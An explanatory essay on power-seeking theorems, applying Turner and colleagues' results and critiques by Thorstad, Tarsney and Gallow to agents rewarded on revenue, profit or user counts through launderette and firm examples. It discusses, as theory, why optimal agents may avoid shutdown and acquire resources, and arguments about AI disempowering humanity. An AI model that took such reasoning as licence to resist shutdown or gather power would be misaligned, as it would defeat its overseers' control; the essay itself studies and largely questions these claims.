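# What power-seeking theorems say about agents rewarded on revenue, profit or user counts

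## Revenue, profit and user counts as reward functions

Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which a goal-directed agent does best by gaining power or resources, or by avoiding shutdown, across many of the goals it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled an agent that spends resources in different regions of a universe and gains more resources by acting there. Both works are part of a debate over whether advanced AI systems will seek power whatever people build them for.

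Neither work is about companies. But revenue, profit and number of users are obvious targets to give an AI system that runs a business, and a business can hardly pursue them without money, equipment and staff. Whether the theorems prove that an agent with a commercial target will acquire as much as it can depends on what counts as an agent, a goal and a score.

### An agent that manages a launderette

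In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or a person. Turner and colleagues place it in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and transition probabilities, where the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and action. The present state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, such as a debt.

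Suppose the agent manages a launderette and makes one decision a year. Three states are enough to model this: a small shop, a shop under refit and a large shop. In the small shop, the agent can carry on and stay there for another year, or it can refit. Refitting leads to a year of building work and then to the large shop permanently. These transitions are certain. If the builders overran one year in five, the refit state would lead to the large shop with probability 0.8 and back to itself with probability 0.2.

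A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent's score comes from the numbers it collects. If the reward is yearly revenue in thousands of dollars, the small shop might get 40, the refit 10 and the large shop 50. Profit or a count of lost items would assign different numbers to the same three states. Turner and colleagues start from a "rewardless MDP", a Markov decision process with only states, actions and transitions, and then ask which actions are optimal as the reward function varies.

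A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Comparing policies takes an exchange rate between years, and this is the job of the discount factor, written γ: a number between 0 and 1 by which each further period of delay multiplies the value of a reward. A policy that leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the value

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

or the expected value of that sum where chance plays a part. An optimal policy is one that collects at least as much expected reward as any other.

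In the launderette, the refit reduces revenue by 30 in its first year and adds 10 in every later year. Discounted to the year of the refit, the later gains are worth 10γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 30 when γ is above 0.75. An agent with γ above 0.75 therefore enlarges the shop, while a less patient agent with the same goal and the same shop leaves it alone.

### Final and instrumental goals

Revenue is the patient agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The larger shop is an instrumental goal because the agent wants it only for the extra revenue. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means serve a wide range of final goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists several, including self-preservation, better technology and more resources. It argues that having them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations",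 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom's argument for unlimited resource acquisition depends on resources being easy to acquire. With mature technology, an agent could build one self-copying probe and let it produce the rest. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might then keep acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, provided that doing so had no relevant downside. Bostrom wrote that agents without such easy means of acquisition may often find that investing in more resources is not worthwhile, and the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. Both conditions can apply to an agent running a launderette. Its machines cost money, which may also be what its score measures, and it may have a competitor across the road.

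### What accountants and product teams count

Revenue is the top line of a company's income statement. IAS Plus' *IFRS 15*, a summary of the international accounting standard, defines it as income from the company's ordinary activities, so a bank loan does not count as revenue even though it brings in cash.

Profit, or net income, is what remains of revenue after expenses. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *What is an income statement?*, revenue of $835,000 leaves a profit of $291,000 after the cost of goods, overheads, interest and tax. Revenue and profit are flows, measured over a period, while cash, machines and debts are stocks, measured at a moment. Each period's profit goes into retained earnings, which is a stock on the balance sheet.

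Profit also differs from cash flow, most of all when a firm is buying equipment. Companies spread the cost of long-lived assets over the periods in which they use them, a practice called depreciation (SEC, *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement*, 2007). Say the launderette's refit includes $20,000 of machines that last four years. The owner pays for them in the refit year, but the accountant charges $5,000 to each of the next four years, when the machines are running. With other costs of $15,000 in the refit year and $33,000 a year afterwards, the shop loses $5,000 and then makes a profit of $12,000 a year. Its cash flow is minus $25,000 and then plus $17,000 a year. Both add up to $43,000 over the five years, but in the first year an agent rewarded on cash flow has a much stronger reason to put off the purchase than one rewarded on profit.

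The gap can be very large. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that it spent $69.7 billion on property and equipment in 2025. Depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for intangible assets) reduced that year's profit by only $18.6 billion, so most of the spending had not yet been counted as an expense.

User counts have no such bottom line. The SEC's 2020 guidance on performance indicators included total customers or subscribers and daily or monthly active users among its examples, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020). Somebody has to decide who is a user, what counts as activity and over what period. For the monthly figures that European law requires, the software company Adobe takes a snapshot, at the end of each week, of logged-in members with some product activity,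 according to Adobe's *EU Monthly Active Users* (2026). A count of registered accounts would give a different number and respond differently to events. A customer who loses interest drops out of the active users but stays among the registered accounts until someone deletes the record.

Of the three metrics, only profit accounts for the company's costs, so the three can easily move in different directions. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue rose 28% from a year earlier and its daily users rose 3%, but its costs rose 55% and its net income fell 14% (Meta, 2026).

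### Four ways of keeping score

A single metric can correspond to several reward functions. "Maximize revenue" could mean maximizing revenue in each period, total revenue over some term, the long-run average, or the level of revenue on the last day. The launderette's two policies produce the following revenue, in thousands of dollars, with the refit year as year one.

| Scoring rule | Carry on | Refit |
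|---|---|---|
| Each year's revenue, γ = 0.5, no end date | 80 | 60 |
| Each year's revenue, γ = 0.9, no end date | 400 | 460 |
| Running total over three years | 120 | 110 |
| Long-run average per year | 40 | 50 |
| Final level: revenue in the third year | 40 | 50 |

Two of the five rules favour the small shop and three favour the large one. The long-run average is the most extreme of them, because no finite stretch of bad years affects it. Even a decade-long refit would be optimal under that rule, as long as it eventually produced the large shop. Turner and colleagues treat the average as the limiting case in which γ approaches 1. The final level also ignores the bad year, but because it counts only the end result.

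A running total is also easy to code incorrectly. If the programmer gives the total so far as the reward at the end of each year, then over three years the first year's takings count three times, the second year's twice and the third year's once. Carrying on then scores 240 and refitting scores 180, a gap of 60 compared with 10 under the plain total.

These rules fit an MDP only if the state contains everything the reward depends on. The state "small shop" is enough for a reward on this year's revenue. A reward on the final year's revenue also needs the date, and a reward on the running total needs the revenue so far. A reward on cash flow needs the age of the machines, since the agent must pay to replace them when they wear out.

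Profit splits in the same way, but an agent can also be rewarded on its closing cash balance. The change in that balance equals total cash flow over the term, so the agent is in effect maximizing total cash flow. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page on a simulated vending business for AI agents, describes a score of this kind, the money balance after one year. That balance excludes the value of unsold goods, which an accountant would list as an asset.

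Sums of user counts are less informative than sums of revenue or profit. Twelve monthly figures of 1,000 active users add up to 12,000 user-months, whether the same 1,000 people stay all year or a different 1,000 appear each month. A running total of new sign-ups cannot fall, so an agent rewarded on that total gains nothing by keeping a customer who has already joined, unless the customer brings in others.

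### What the theorems would have to settle

People already give AI systems such targets. In 2025 Anthropic told its model Claude to run a small shop in its San Francisco office and generate profits (Anthropic, *Project Vend*). Within a year the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, went further and trained a language model on profit. The model received a reward of 1 when it finished a simulated wholesaler's quarter with more profit than a reference run, and 0 otherwise. This is another reward function that goes by the name of profit, and it gives the same reward for beating the reference by one dollar as by a thousand.

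Most commercial uses of reward-based training are narrower than this. In the production systems covered by *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learning algorithm controls one component and the rest of the system stays in place. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an advertising model trained on click-through rates. The model can suggest wordings, which the advertiser is free to ignore, and it has no budget of its own.

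An agent that does control a budget can acquire more inputs, which are the things it buys and controls in order to act, such as machines, staff and advertising. It can also acquire more wealth, which is what it owns after paying. The refit gives the launderette more machines and, for some years, less cash. An agent rewarded on revenue might keep adding inputs while its wealth fell, and one rewarded on its closing balance might build up wealth while cutting its inputs.

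The first question is whether the theorems imply anything about revenue, profit or user counts beyond what they imply about goals in general. If they don't, the second is which features of the objective and the business determine whether acquiring resources is optimal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, presents instrumental convergence as a way to predict an agent's behaviour when its final goals are unknown. The launderette's owner chose the goal and so already knows it. Tarsney also observes that the existing theorems rest on substantial assumptions, such as a discounted sum of rewards or, in the case of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, particular rules for how resources in one period generate new ones in the next. Turner and colleagues' main results concern most reward functions, so they need not hold for a particular one such as revenue.

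## What Turner and colleagues proved about most reward functions

In a simple example, an agent makes one permanent choice for a firm. It can close the firm or turn it into a niche seller, a discounter or a free platform. Each outcome has a yearly score under each of three metrics, and the year of the decision scores zero under all three.

| Metric | Closed | Niche seller | Discounter | Free platform |
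|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Profit | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Users | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

An agent rewarded on revenue chooses the discounter, one rewarded on profit chooses the niche seller, and one rewarded on users chooses the platform. We don't need a theorem to see this. Turner and colleagues studied what happens when the reward values are reassigned among the outcomes. Their proof doesn't rely on any facts about firms, but their results imply that keeping this firm open is optimal for most reward functions.

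### Visit distributions and POWER

A visit distribution lists how much time a policy spends in each state, with later periods discounted. For a policy π that starts in state s, the entry for any state is

P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …

where Pₜ is the probability that the agent is in that state after t periods. If the agent picks the discounter, the entry for the undecided firm is 1, the entry for the discounter is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the other entries are 0. With γ = 0.9 the two entries are 1 and 9. The entries of any visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

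A policy's value is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by that state's reward. When the reward is revenue, the discounter's value is 1 × 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 and the niche seller's is 36.

This separates what the agent can do from what it gets for doing it. The set of visit distributions available from a state describes the agent's options there and doesn't depend on the reward function. The undecided firm has four visit distributions, and the closed firm has one. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is better than every other for some reward function at some discount factor. All four of the undecided firm's options pass this test. If the firm could switch freely between two forms, alternating between them forever would fail the test, because settling in the better form is always at least as good.

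POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, measures how well an agent could do from a state across a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy for the reward function R, starting from s. E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions, whose rewards must lie within some bounds. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the present state's reward whatever it does next. Without the subtraction, a state could count as powerful merely because the distribution assigns it high rewards. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an amount per period. This is needed because the periods after the present one have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

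Revenue's four numbers can be assigned to the firm's four end states in 24 ways, treated here as equally likely. The undecided firm can always reach the state assigned 10, so its POWER is 10 at every discount factor. The closed firm can only get the number assigned to its own state, which averages 4. The corresponding figures are 2 and −0.5 for profit, and 20 and 6.5 for user counts.

A state's POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If all the weight were on a function that gives reward only for being closed, the closed firm would have as much POWER as any state can have.

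An agent's POWER can also fall when its business grows. The launderette's agent can keep its small shop or refit it as a permanent large one with more machines. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the small shop's POWER approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. That is the expected value of the larger of two draws, since the agent can still settle in either shop. The large shop's POWER is 1/2, the expected value of a single draw.

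A purchase also adds little POWER if the agent can easily reverse it. Turner and colleagues proved that when an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.1. A patient agent that can buy a machine and return to exactly its earlier position one period later therefore has almost the same POWER with the machine as without it.

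### Copies, orbits and the meaning of "most"

To compare two sets of options without choosing a goal, Turner and colleagues look for a copy of one inside the other. Set A contains a copy of set B if relabelling the states turns every option in B into an option in A. The relabelling must be an involution, which swaps some states in pairs and leaves the rest alone. For example, swapping the labels "closed" and "niche seller" turns the option of being closed forever into the option of being a niche seller forever. The options that keep the firm open therefore contain a copy of closing, and they also include the discounter and the platform.

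Applying the same relabelling to a reward function moves its numbers between states. The function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that such relabellings can produce. Revenue's orbit over the four end states has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 members.

The firm stays in its end state forever, so at any discount factor above 0 the best choice is the end state with the largest number. For revenue, that number is 10. Of the 24 reward functions, 6 assign it to "closed", because the other three numbers can then be arranged in 6 orders, and the other 18 assign it to one of the open forms. The same count applies to profit, where the largest number is 2, and to users, where it is 20, so these orbits also split 18 to 6. Any four different numbers would give the same split.

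Strictly, the orbit also reassigns the undecided firm's number. Every policy collects that number exactly once, so it never affects the choice. With five different numbers, the full orbit has 120 members, which split 90 to 30.

The paper's definition of "most" does not require a strict majority. One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. Ties are not counted, and an even split is enough. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same number is alone in its orbit and favours neither action, so that orbit meets the definition at 0 to 0. The definition therefore guarantees only that the first action is at least as good as the second for at least half of every orbit.

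However, the result applies to every orbit, meaning every set of reward functions that are permutations of one another. A weaker result might have covered only reward functions drawn at random, leaving open the possibility that some family of goals was an exception. Turner and colleagues point out that their results also hold for individual reward functions, but this is easy to misread. For revenue, it means that where the theorem applies, most permutations of the revenue reward function favor power-seeking. Whether that tells us anything about revenue itself is a separate question.

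### Keeping options open at any discount factor

Proposition 6.9 in the paper compares two actions available in the same state. Call the state s, and call the actions "stay" and "quit". Suppose that the visit distributions available after staying contain a copy of those available after quitting. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

1. If the agent can never return to s after quitting, then for most reward distributions staying leads to at least as much POWER as quitting.
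2. If the only way from s to any of the states that follow staying or quitting is to take one of those two actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then for most reward functions staying is optimal at least as often as quitting.

Both conclusions hold for every discount factor γ from 0 to 1. If staying also offers some non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statements fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because some orbits strictly favour staying.

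The firm can meet these conditions, but only if its timing is right. Suppose closing takes a year of winding down, and staying open takes a year of planning, after which the agent picks one of the three open forms. Swapping "winding down" with "planning" and "closed" with "niche seller" turns the path to closure into a path to the niche seller. The agent never returns to the undecided state, and it reaches each later state only through the matching first action. Staying open also gives it two extra options, the discounter and the platform. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies, and it favours staying open for both patient and impatient agents.

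If the firm can close at once, without the winding-down year, the proposition no longer applies, even though the firm has the same four outcomes as before. With γ = 0.9, the visit distribution for closing has an entry of 9 for "closed", while the one for the niche seller has an entry of only 8.1, because the planning year comes first. Relabelling changes which state an entry belongs to but not its value, so it cannot produce the copy that the proposition requires.

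Turner acknowledged the problem on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, where he called it "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". He gave the example of a shopper who wants various things from the grocery store and can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. Anything the shopper can do after ending the friendship is also possible after asking for a lift, and some things are possible only with the lift. The argument works because the two calls are otherwise alike.

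### Average reward and closing for good

Timing matters less to an agent that maximizes its average reward per period. For this agent, Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state. Formally, each is the limit of (1 − γ) times a visit distribution as γ approaches 1. The firm has four recurrent state distributions, each with all its time in a different end state. The planning year and the winding-down year have zero share, so it no longer matters whether closing takes a year.

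Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run options. It requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, and that the options in the two sets share no states with any non-dominated option outside them. For most reward functions, the larger set then contains an average-optimal option at least as often as the smaller set does. As before, the reverse does not hold if the larger set has a non-dominated option outside the copy.

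Corollary 6.14 applies this to 1-cycles, which are states where some action is certain to keep the agent in place. If the agent can settle in at least two 1-cycles, then for most reward functions, it is average-optimal to end up outside any given one at least as often as in it. If there is a third, the reverse does not hold. The firm has four such states, including "closed", so both parts of the corollary apply to "closed".

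The corollary concerns where the agent ends up, so the agent may still pass through other states on the way. A robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room may cross that spot on its way elsewhere, and an agent running a shop may close it for August. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so one that is going to end up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that where shutdown is a terminal state and other 1-cycles are available, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, without relying on the game's usual score. If moving left means that a ghost catches the player at once, going right is better under most reward functions, because thousands of other endings and loops are still possible that way.

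The number of different endings matters. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Turner about a version of Pac-Man in which every game finishes on the same "game over" screen. Turner agreed that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend to prefer survival, since the long run is the same whatever the player does. He also agreed with Filan's objection that this makes such agents a poor model of how smart agents would behave, and suggested looking instead at agents that discount the future only slightly.

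The launderette has two endings, the small shop and the large one. Of the six ways to assign the numbers 40, 10 and 50 to its three states, three give the large shop the higher long-run average and three give the small shop the higher one. The corollary therefore holds in both directions and gives no reason to expect expansion. If the large shop could also become a café or a laundry service for hotels, more assignments would make refitting better than staying small, because of the two additional endings rather than the additional machines.

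### The swap that proves it

The same argument underlies both results. In the firm it goes as follows.

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for closed, 4 for the niche seller, 0 for the discounter and 2 for the platform, so closing is strictly better than staying open. Swapping the numbers for "closed" and "niche seller" gives the niche seller 10 and "closed" 4, which makes staying open strictly better. The same swap works for any reward function that favours closing, so each one has a partner that favours staying open.

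No two reward functions that favour closing can have the same partner, because repeating the exchange brings back the original. So the orbit has at least as many members that favour staying open as favour closing. This argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers, so the result holds in every orbit.

The same reasoning applies to larger sets of options. After the exchange, the copy inside the larger set is worth what the best option in the smaller set was worth before. The smaller set is now worth only what the copy was worth before, which was never more than the value of the best option in the larger set. The condition about shared states excludes cases where the exchange also changes the value of an option outside both sets. Suppose the firm could also run a seasonal business, working as a niche seller in summer and doing something in winter that it cannot do all year. If that business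 belonged to neither set, the exchange would change its value too, and it might become worth more than both sets.

A single exchange shows only that the 6 reward functions that favour closing have 6 counterparts. Exchanging "closed" with the discounter gives another 6, and exchanging it with the platform gives 6 more. The three groups don't overlap, because the 10 is in a different place in each, so together they make 18. Theorem 6.13 does not include this step of adding the groups together. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million suitable exchanges must create stronger incentives than an environment with one, and left the question open.

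### Resources are a conjecture

The theorems compare sets of options and include no quantity that stands for money, machines or staff. In the paper's discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that an optimal agent with γ close to 1 will usually gain power by building up resources, and that this will leave any other agents around it worse off.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding link for optimality, between average-optimal policies and policies that are optimal at γ near 1, to future work.

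Connecting resources with options is harder. To use the theorems, one would have to show that a richer position contains a copy of every option available in the poorer one. That is plausible for cash, since a firm with $1 million can usually do everything it could have done with $100,000, and more. It is much less plausible once the firm has spent the cash on a building it cannot sell. Even for cash, the comparison is only between having the money and not having it, which leaves out what the agent gives up to get it.

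Turner and colleagues write that they have not yet formally explained whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to take power away from others. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, since learned policies are rarely optimal and in many real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state.

Turner was later harsher, in a 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the same line of work. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The wider thesis of instrumental convergence is still disputed. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough to support the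 fear that AI will disempower humanity.

### Equal weights, irregular randomness and detours

Among other warnings, Turner and colleagues caution that even within the theorems' setting, "most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight. A version of revenue that credits a closed firm with 10 a year counts as much as the real one. They note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, and that designers usually try to write a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard.

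Irregular randomness in an environment can also destroy the exact copies that Theorem 6.13 needs. Suppose that each open form of the firm loses 3% of its time to strikes, while a closed firm is closed all the time. The niche seller's long-run distribution then has entries of 0.97 and 0.03, while the closed firm's has a single entry of 1. No relabelling can turn one into the other, so the theorem no longer applies. Yet if strikes score zero, counting the 24 reward functions by hand still gives 18 to 6 under all three metrics. Turner said on AXRP that he suspected a tiny change in the transition probabilities should not overturn the conclusion, and that some weakened version would survive. He is right in this example, but the paper does not prove it in general.

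Finally, the action that leads to more POWER can be a detour, which can make it less likely to be optimal. In an environment from an appendix to the paper, going north leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER of 2/3, but north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend a turn upgrading the teleporter to reach that spot too. Most people want to go somewhere other than that spot, so they would teleport at once instead of upgrading.

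The same thing can happen to the firm. Suppose that a platform needs a licence, which takes an additional year and scores nothing. The agent can choose among the other three outcomes without the licence, or get it and then choose among all four. Take γ = 0.9 and let revenue's 24 permutations be equally likely. With the licence, the agent always gets 10 but a year later, so that route's POWER is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Without it, the best available reward is 10 in 18 cases and 4 in the other 6, which averages 8.5. Getting the licence therefore leads to more POWER, yet it is optimal for only 6 of the 24 reward functions. It gains the agent 5 per period in those 6 cases and loses it 1 in the other 18. POWER averages these amounts, whereas "most" only counts how many reward functions favour each route.

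The two measures agree when each action leads to its own separate set of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. For most reward functions, the action that leads to the larger set then has at least as much POWER and is average-optimal at least as often. Turner and colleagues expect such choices to be reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. Closing a firm for good is an example, but getting a licence is not, because the agent can become the niche seller or the discounter with or without one.

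## Whether the count says anything about one chosen objective

A firm's owner who had read about the theorems might argue that an agent that maximizes revenue will gain power, because most reward functions make it optimal to gain power and revenue is a reward function.

The first premise is true only if "power" means a wider choice of endings. In the example of the firm that can close or become a niche seller, a discounter or a free platform, 18 of revenue's 24 permutations favour staying open. That count does not involve machines, staff or cash, which Turner and colleagues cover only in a conjecture. The second premise holds as long as the states record everything that revenue depends on. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because "most" allows exceptions and revenue may be one of them. To find out, the owner has to compare the revenue from each ending, and doing that doesn't require the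 count.

### The firm in a bad market

Suppose costs rise until no form of the firm can make a profit. The niche seller now loses 1 a year, the discounter loses 2 and the platform still loses 3. Revenue and user numbers stay as they were.

| Metric | Closed | Niche seller | Discounter | Free platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Profit | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Users | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

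An agent rewarded on profit now closes the firm, because 0 is better than −1. One rewarded on revenue still runs the discounter, and one rewarded on users still runs the platform.

The tally for profit is still 18 to 6, as it is for any four different numbers, so it doesn't show that the market has changed. The change only moved the real profit function from the 18 to the 6.

POWER doesn't reflect the change either. If all 24 permutations are equally likely, staying open leads to POWER of −0.25 and closing leads to POWER of −1.5. The profit maximizer closes despite the lower POWER because its score depends on its own reward function, not on the average over the other 23.

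### What "individual reward functions" means

The remark by Turner and colleagues that their results hold for individual reward functions doesn't rescue the owner's argument.

The theorems concern probability distributions over reward functions. If we know the goal, the distribution puts all its weight on one function. For profit in the bad market, closing is then optimal with probability 1 and staying open with probability 0. The theorem compares how many of profit's 24 permutations favour each action, but this tally doesn't show which action the original function favours. The theorem still holds when we know the goal, but we can use the tally to predict the agent's action only if we are uncertain about the goal.

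### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad makes a related objection, that facts about permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent maximizes its own values, so we can infer little about what it will do from what it would do with permuted values.

His example is an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with a number from either room would make it enter that room instead. The eight numbers can be arranged in 1,680 distinct ways, and for an agent that maximizes its long-run average value, only 321 of them make shutdown strictly best, but the agent with the original values still has no reason to stay on.

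Thorstad considers whether the count might matter because the agent was lucky to get its values, and slightly different training would have given it a permutation of them. He replies with the case of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't plausible that this person could easily have had these values reversed. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added as options, three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

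*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) distinguishes an internal and an external reading of the count. On the internal reading, the count concerns how an agent with fixed beliefs about its reward will behave. But the agent's expected reward already includes any uncertainty it has, so counting permutations adds nothing to the prediction. On the external reading, the count concerns what designers or environments could easily have produced instead, and Thorstad argues that claims about this need separate support.

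That support is hard to find for a commercial objective. An owner who tries to specify revenue could realistically count orders before refunds, or bookings that customers never pay for, but a closed firm would still score zero under either mistake. A permutation of revenue might give the closed firm 10 a year and the discounter nothing, and an owner is very unlikely to make that mistake.

### From keeping options to acquiring resources

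Thorstad also says the argument shifts its premise. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Fears of catastrophe depend on the third claim. He argues that the theorems instead support a claim about avoiding shutdown, which would explain why an agent that already wants to disempower people is hard to stop, but doesn't show that an agent would want to do so.

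He adds that an agent has more power in Turner and colleagues' sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Such an agent could want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

He is arguing against a claim about catastrophe, which is much stronger than anything the firm's owner needs. But the owner's argument has a similar gap. The revenue maximizer keeps the firm open, but it might do so by running a discounter of the same size forever. Whether it buys a second warehouse depends on how much revenue the warehouse would add, which the four-outcome model leaves out.

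### The count as a prior

The best reply to the inertness objection is that the count is meant for people who don't know the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues write that someone without prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking wherever the theorems' conditions hold.

Tarsney makes this kind of ignorance precise with a "random agent", whose utility function gives a number to each final outcome and is drawn at random under three conditions. First, every assignment of numbers to outcomes is as likely as any of its permutations. Second, no range of assignments is ruled out in advance. Third, the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

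An outsider in this position who also knows that the agent ranks the firm's four endings without ties should assign a probability of 3/4 to the agent keeping the firm open, because each ending is equally likely to be its favourite and the firm stays open in three of the four. Thorstad's example of the old lady doesn't contradict this, because we already know a great deal about what people value. The disagreement is over how much we know about what AI agents value.

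We know a lot about a commercial agent. If the outsider learns that the goal is profit and that the market is bad, the probability of staying open falls from 3/4 to 0. If the outsider learns only that the goal is revenue, profit or users, and thinks each equally likely, the probability becomes 2/3, since two of the three favour staying open. More generally, it is 1 − q, where q is the probability that the goal is profit, and it doesn't depend on the original 3/4.

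The outsider might still doubt that the agent has adopted the goal its owner set, but they wouldn't be completely ignorant of what it wants. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts as a fair concern that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task than to want any one of countless other things. He sets the concern aside to study random desires, but someone predicting the behaviour of a particular commercial agent can't ignore it.

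### Counting only plausible metrics

We can use what we know to count over a smaller class of objectives. Of revenue's 24 permutations, 18 assign the closed firm 2, 4 or 10 a year, although it sells nothing. Keeping only the permutations that assign it 0 leaves six for each metric.

| Metric | All permutations: open to closed | Closed firm scores 0: open to closed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 18 to 6 | 6 to 0 |
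| Profit, original market | 18 to 6 | 6 to 0 |
| Profit, bad market | 18 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Users | 18 to 6 | 6 to 0 |

The smaller counts are more informative, but they don't follow from the theorem. Its proof relies on swapping the scores of "closed" and an open form, which isn't allowed in the smaller class because it would give the closed firm a score other than 0. The results in the right-hand column follow from the fact that revenue and user numbers can't fall below zero, but profit can.

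Another approach is to keep all the permutations and give the implausible ones less weight. Suppose that exchanging "closed" with an open form never makes an objective more than k times less likely. These exchanges give each reward function that favours closing three counterparts of its own that favour staying open, so the total weight in favour of staying open is at least 3/k times the weight in favour of closing, which gives

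probability of staying open ≥ 3/(3 + k).

With equal weights, k is 1 and the guarantee is 75%. If people are up to 10 times as likely to use a metric as one of these permuted versions, the guarantee falls to 23%, and with a factor of 100 it falls to 3%. These are only lower bounds. An agent rewarded on revenue keeps this firm open whatever k is, because revenue is positive only when the firm is open.

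Weighting by simplicity has a similar effect. Suppose an objective's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. "Total payments from customers" is short, while a permuted version needs the same description plus an instruction to exchange two endings. If that instruction takes 7 bits, k is 128 and the guarantee falls to about 2%. Simplicity also doesn't favour growth in itself. "Keep payments to suppliers as low as possible" is about as short as "maximize payments from customers", and an agent could fully satisfy it by closing the firm.

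The same problem arises with any list of plausible metrics. Businesses also try to reduce complaints, refunds, accidents and energy use, and a closed firm has none of these. A list of eight such measures plus revenue and users would favour closing by 8 to 2. Counting monthly revenue, annual revenue and number of orders as separate metrics would shift the balance towards staying open. Without data on how often people give agents each metric, the tally mainly reflects which metrics the writer chose to list.

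In the 2024 paper, Thorstad calls this general weakness "designer neutrality". The models assume almost nothing about the people who choose the goal, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgment. Designers who choose a commercial metric have already used such judgment, whether well or badly.

### Random goals and the price of resources

Even complete ignorance of the goal may not support a prediction that the agent will acquire resources. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent with random desires. We expect the agent to like every outcome equally, and we think its actual liking for an outcome is as likely to be above that expectation by any given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much it likes one outcome gives us no information about how much it likes another. Under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer any option A to any option B as the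 reverse, even if A means acquiring resources and B means leaving them alone. The launderette example has the same symmetry, since the permutations split evenly between the small shop and the large one.

Gallow does find that random desires favour some kinds of choice, including those that leave more choices for later. This explains the firm's 18 to 6. But the option that leaves more choices may not be the one that brings more safety or wealth. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. With random desires of a suitable kind, it will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

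An agent with random desires is also more likely to prefer options that leave less to chance, at least if we expect the same bell-shaped spread of desirability for every outcome. Gallow scores each option by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes, so a certain outcome scores 1 and a fifty-fifty gamble scores 0.71. When there are three or more options, a higher score makes an option more likely to be the best one. This tendency counts against expansion when a firm knows exactly what will happen if it carries on as it is, but has only an even chance of success if it expands.

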